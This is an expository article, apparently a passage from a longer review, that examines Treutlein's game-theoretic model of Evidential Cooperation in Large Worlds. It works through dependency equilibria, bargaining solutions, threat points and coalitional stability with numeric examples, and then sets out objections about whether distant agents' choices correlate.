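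This result requires more than independence in the limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, when joint cooperation is certain, the actions are trivially independent because neither can vary, yet joint cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. The actions are dependent only in the distributions that approach this limit. This complication does not arise when every combination of actions has positive probability. For that case, *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) characterizes the Nash equilibria as the dependency equilibria of rank one, in which each joint probability is a product of one probability per player.

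### What the assumptions do

Additive separability matters less to the theorem than to its application. Theorem 38 does not assume it, and the proof of Theorem 51 does not split a type's expected utility into separate contributions. In applications, additive separability makes the comparison profile simple, because each type serves only its own values. It also makes the set of feasible payoffs convex, so the Nash bargaining solution selects a single payoff for each type.

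Anonymity keeps the model small. Without it, a profile would have to specify an action for every type in every universe, and beliefs would have to distinguish between universes that people on Earth cannot tell apart.

The common prior determines what each type believes about the others. The proof uses only those beliefs, wherever they come from. But to find the bargaining solution, players must also work out how much other types expect to gain, which requires knowing what those types believe. Treutlein warns that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis".

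Players must also share a belief about actions, including which compromise the others will choose. Agreeing on the payoffs may not be enough. In one of Treutlein's examples, the bargaining solution gives two players 1 each, but several pairs of actions produce these payoffs. If the players choose actions from different pairs, one can end up with 2.5 and the other with −0.5, which is below the disagreement point of 0. With additive separability, this cannot happen if the boundary of the feasible set has no straight stretches, and Treutlein expects it to be rare in practice.

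Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents and types so that the sums and probabilities are well defined. He thinks the conclusions would plausibly survive a solution to the problems of infinite ethics, but is less confident that they hold for a continuum of value systems. If there are about as many types as players, each type may have only a few members, and a player's contribution to its own values may no longer be negligible.

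The model also treats ECL as a single decision to adopt a policy and stick to it. The commitment binds only the player who makes it, so it is not a contract with the others. That player cannot later abandon the compromise, even if learning more about their own situation turns the expected gain into a loss. Treutlein considers this assumption reasonable if agents can commit themselves or will never learn enough to change their assessment.

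In the continuous model, players of the same type act alike by assumption. ECL also requires dependence between types, which is harder to justify. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

The prisoner's dilemma with ten players shows why this matters. Treutlein represents partial similarity as uncertainty about whether another player belongs to a group of correlated cooperators or acts independently. Suppose that all players of one's own type belong to the group, and that each player of the other type does so with probability k. The condition for cooperation becomes

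−1 + 9(−½ + k) ≥ 0

so k must be at least about 0.61. With very many players the threshold falls towards 1/2, but no further. If the players of both types are equally likely to belong to the group, a probability of about 0.22 is enough for ten players, and the threshold approaches 0 as the number of players grows. In a large universe it therefore matters little how rare correlated agents are overall, but it matters a great deal whether they are rarer among those with different values.

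### How beliefs about types limit the gains

Players' beliefs about how common each type is also affect how much they can gain from cooperating, as in the earlier example with two equally likely types, square-root returns and one unit of resources per player. For a very large number of players, Treutlein derives the gain as a function of p, the probability a player assigns to any other player sharing their type.

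Suppose that every player produces x for their own type and y for the other. Since producing x costs x² units, the budget is x² + y² = 1. The expected contribution from one other player is

px + (1 − p)y

If everyone serves only their own values, x is 1 and the contribution is p. The best symmetric compromise, which is also the Nash bargaining solution, makes x and y proportional to p and 1 − p. It raises the contribution to √(p² + (1 − p)²), so the proportional gain is

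√(p² + (1 − p)²)/p − 1

The table also gives the gains for logarithmic returns, calculated from Treutlein's formula for a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another player shares one's type | Resources spent on the other type, square-root returns | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 3/4 | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| 9/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% |

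With square-root returns, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the probability that another player has the other type. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". As the other type becomes less likely, a player expects help from fewer players, and each of them gives less. With logarithmic returns, the gain shrinks more slowly because returns diminish faster, so a small share of a player's resources can still do a lot for the other type. The compromise is a dependency equilibrium in every row of the table, whether the gain is 93% or 0.6%.

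## What the theorem shows about acausal cooperation

Treutlein's theorem supports the Nash bargain between Alice and Bob, but also almost any other bargain they might strike. The efficient outcomes that leave both at least as well off as they would be without a compromise range from 10 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob, where Bob gets the whole gain, to 12.5 for Alice and 3.16 for Bob, where Alice gets it. All of these are dependency equilibria, and so are many wasteful outcomes, including the one in which both keep everything.

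### Why the Nash solution?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each player could gain, which is 5 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob. It gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02, compared with 11.31 and 3.84 under the Nash solution. The theorem supports both solutions equally well. Treutlein accepts that dependency equilibria alone "won't be useful in constraining beliefs" about what others will do.

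The case for the Nash solution is therefore separate. People who cannot communicate may still coordinate on an option that stands out, called a focal point or Schelling point. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could stand out in this way to reasoners in many parts of the universe. It has a short formula, and several sets of simple axioms lead to it, as do models of bargaining. In the best-known model, players take turns making offers, and talks may break down after any refusal. As the risk of a breakdown shrinks towards zero, the agreement they reach in equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

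This solution, which Nash published in 1950, also predates Kalai and Smorodinsky's by 25 years, and Treutlein's Google Scholar searches consistently returned more than ten times as many papers about it as about theirs. Treutlein reasons that other civilizations are more likely to find an idea that economists on Earth found early.

Treutlein also argues that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats shared values badly. Suppose three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have identical values, so any gain for one is an equal gain for the other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared values and half to the third player. The shared gain appears twice in the Nash product, so the Nash solution gives the shared values two thirds, the same total the two players would receive if they had separate goals.

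In a footnote, Treutlein calls the focal-point argument informal and "a judgement of psychological plausibility". The counts of papers cover only work written on Earth, and Treutlein grants that Nash's fame may have inflated them. The haggling models describe players who exchange offers, and Treutlein can only hope that similar results hold for agents who can't. Even if everyone settled on the Nash solution, they would still need to use the same disagreement point, and the choice of that point can change the outcome a great deal.

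### Threats

One alternative disagreement point comes from a model of threats that Nash published in 1953. Each player first chooses a threat, which is what they will do if there is no agreement. The players then receive the Nash bargaining solution computed from those threats. At the threat point, no player could get a better bargain by choosing a different threat.

In Treutlein's Example 60, the first player chooses a row and the second a column. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

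| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| b₂ | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is b₂ and a₂, which gives both players 3. If that is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 4 each. But the second player can threaten to play a₃, which would cost the second player 1 and the first player 6. The threat point is then (−3, 2), and the solution computed from it is (2.5, 4.75). The first player does worse than with no compromise at all. (Treutlein gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but those figures are the gains over the threat point.)

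By Proposition 61, the Nash solution computed from a threat point is also a dependency equilibrium. The proof uses the threats as the comparison profile. Suppose a player could get more than the bargain offers by changing their own action while the others carried out their threats. That action would have been a better threat, because the resulting bargain would have to give the player at least that higher payoff. This contradicts the definition of the threat point. In the example, the first player can get at most −3 against a₃, and the second can get at most 3 against b₂, so both prefer the bargain.

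Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, where nobody makes them explicitly, and suggests that rational agents should not give in to coercion anyway. Both points may be right, but they are reasons for rejecting certain beliefs, and the definition of a dependency equilibrium does not distinguish the belief that others would stop helping from the belief that they would retaliate.

### Deals that leave someone out

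In a bargaining problem, an agreement fails unless everyone accepts it. Agents in ECL could also compromise with some of the others and ignore the rest. Treutlein calls an outcome coalitionally stable if no group of players can make all its members better off by splitting away. In Example 64, three players each choose one of three actions or a mixture of them. Each entry lists an action's utility for players 1, 2 and 3.

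| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If all three serve themselves, each gets 3. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 gains the most while doing nothing for the others. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each if they both took action 2, which would leave player 3 with 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, because it also gives player 3 the largest gain.

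Both the Nash solution and the pair's deal are dependency equilibria, since nobody gets less than 3 in either. The beliefs that support the Nash solution look odd here, though. In the theorem's proof, player 1 switching entirely to action 2 is evidence that player 2 has turned selfish, so player 1 expects only 2.5. But player 2 is in exactly the same position as player 1, so by the reasoning behind ECL, player 1's switch should be evidence that player 2 switches too, which would give both of them 5.

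Example 66 has different payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Player 3 now benefits when the other two pursue their separate goals. If everyone is selfish, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). If players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other through action 2, the payoffs are (8, 8, 5). With the selfish outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is (6, 6, 17), which players 1 and 2 would abandon for their own deal. No feasible outcome gives players 1 and 2 the 8 each they can secure together while giving player 3 the 15 from the selfish outcome. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, which is the choice made in Proposition 53.

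The pair's deal is itself a dependency equilibrium, although Treutlein's theorem doesn't show this. To apply the theorem, one would need a comparison profile against which player 3 can get no more than 5. Players 1 and 2 would both have to play action 2 in that profile, but then either could get 9 by switching to action 1. A direct calculation from the definition succeeds. Let ε be a small probability, and consider this joint distribution:

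| Actions of players 1, 2 and 3 | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1 − 5ε | 8, 8, 5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | ε | 5, 5, 15 |
| 3, 1, 1 | ε | 3, 8, 16 |
| 1, 3, 1 | ε | 8, 3, 16 |
| 2, 2, 2 | ε | 8, 8, 0 |
| 2, 2, 3 | ε | 8, 8, 0 |

Player 1 always gets 8 from action 2. Action 1 appears in two equally likely rows, which pay 5 and 8, so its conditional expected utility is 6.5. Action 3 yields 3. The same figures hold for player 2. Player 3 gets nothing from actions 2 and 3, and their expected utility from action 1 approaches 5 as ε goes to zero. Each player's part in the deal is therefore their best action in the limit, even though player 3 gets only a third of what they would get if everyone played selfishly.

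Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists under additive separability if outsiders respond to a breakaway group with compromises that are efficient for themselves, and not with deliberate harm. Treutlein then proposes a new disagreement point, meant to make the Nash solution stable. It gives each player the most they can get alone if the others respond with whichever of these compromises is worst for that player. But in Example 64 this again gives each player 3, so the Nash solution is the same and still unstable. A disagreement point that is itself stable would work, but the players would first have to agree on one.

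### What a departure is evidence of

The theorist chooses the beliefs used in the proof, under which Bob gives Alice nothing if she departs even slightly from the bargain. If she instead believed that Bob would honour the bargain as long as she gave him anything at all, she would do best to give him almost nothing. For example, if she gave him a hundredth of a unit, she would expect 13.14 instead of 11.31.

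Nothing in the model makes one of these beliefs more reasonable than the other. The theorem shows that someone could consistently hold beliefs that support the bargain, which is much weaker than showing that Alice should hold them. Treutlein lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference from "I choose the Nash solution" to "others probably choose it too".

Part of the difficulty is that Alice can't settle her beliefs about Bob before she decides. She is trying to predict a similar reasoner who is also trying to predict her, and how she commits to responding to him may affect what she should expect from him. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. DiGiovanni rejects the whole approach, calling equilibrium a "misleading and ill-motivated frame" for game theory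 and especially for acausal trade.

### Do strangers' choices correlate?

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL gives humans and early AI systems any practical guidance, because agents may correlate mainly with those who share their values. In the extreme case, a type's choice is evidence only about its own members, so each type does best by serving its own values, however strongly its members correlate with each other.

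Jim Buhler's 2023 post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar case in more detail, though Buhler considers DiGiovanni's version better and no longer endorses every part of the post. Buhler accepts ECL in theory but doubts that it should change what anyone does. He argues that two agents' choices are correlated only if both agents accept evidential reasoning, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. When two agents meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture, which would also tend to give them similar values.

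Buhler asks whether a person who has just had lunch is more likely to be correlated with their pre-lunch self or with a random superrational agent elsewhere in the universe. Almost anyone would choose the pre-lunch self. But the question compares one near-copy with one stranger, whereas ECL depends on whole populations. Strangers with different values could be so numerous that even rare correlations with them matter.

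Buhler also argues that correlation is fragile, since a change of mood or a different way of hearing the same argument could break it. That would weaken a person's correlation with near-copies as well as with strangers, so by itself it doesn't show that correlated agents share that person's values. But fragility does make it harder to tell which agents are correlated and what they want, and anyone who guesses wrong gives up something and may get nothing in return.

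*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections to ECL, answers some of these points. One reply is that weak correlations add up. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, one can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls. Similarly, a small chance of being correlated with each distant agent can make it almost certain that one is correlated with many of them.

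Having many agents can make up for weak correlations, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, because there are then more correlations with like-minded agents too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two types, cooperation required correlated agents to be at least half as common among the other type as among one's own, regardless of the number of players.

Another reply is that the correlated agents, even if few, might have values typical of a much larger group, such as all civilizations that arose through evolution. Buhler's argument from common origins is an objection to this. If only a narrow range of histories produces agents correlated with a given person, those agents are unlikely to be a representative sample of the larger group.

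The defenders also respond to the problem of choosing a compromise. They grant that distant agents have different options and may disagree about what counts as cooperating, and they mention an argument in unpublished work that this makes ECL irrelevant. They think the uncertainty only reduces the expected benefit. Agents could make the same abstract commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with, and each could work out later what that requires locally. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Lukas Finnveden has a similar idea for agents in unlike situations. He counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, so two agents can do the same thing even when their concrete options have nothing in common.

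A commenter on the defenders' replies objects that intending to help others is different from making one's future self do it. The future self decides again when it is time to make the sacrifice. That decision is evidence about agents who face a similar sacrifice, but perhaps not about agents who are still deciding whether to make the abstract commitment. The defenders' proposal therefore depends on whether people can bind themselves in advance, and Treutlein's model assumes they can. An abstract commitment also doesn't solve the bargaining problem, because "combined values" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights.

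### Can agents disagree about correlations?

A further objection is that there may be no fact about how strongly two agents' choices correlate. Alice can, at least in principle, check a prediction about what Bob does. But if she cooperates, she never learns what Bob would have done had she defected. So agents with equally accurate beliefs about everything that actually happens could still disagree about what their choices indicate.

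Such a disagreement could prevent cooperation without anyone noticing it. Suppose Alice considers committing to cooperate but doesn't, because she expects Bob to respond badly, when in fact he would have reciprocated. Neither of them sees a prediction fail, so neither has reason to change their way of thinking before the next opportunity.

Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, treats correlations as something evidential decision theorists can investigate. New evidence can raise or lower an agent's estimate of a correlation, but the agent can't expect it to do either on average. This explains how one agent could improve its estimates, but not why two agents who never meet would arrive at the same ones. One possible reason is that the best methods for predicting complicated reasoning are much the same everywhere, so capable agents come to share them, but nobody knows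 whether this is true.

The equilibrium condition allows some disagreement between the players, because it compares each player's options separately. Alice might think if she deviated slightly, Bob would give nothing, while Bob thinks Alice would give one unit less for each unit he withholds. Neither would deviate, even though no single joint distribution describes both their beliefs.

The case is harder when the evidence runs in only one direction. If a distant superintelligence already knows what humans do, its choice gives it no new evidence about them, although their choices may still be evidence about what it does. Treutlein's model excludes this, because in a shared joint distribution any dependence between two players is mutual. The defenders of ECL consider a chain in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. They tentatively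 conclude that Alice should help Charlie, the agent whose choice is evidence about hers. If she does, that suggests that Bob follows the same rule and so helps Alice.
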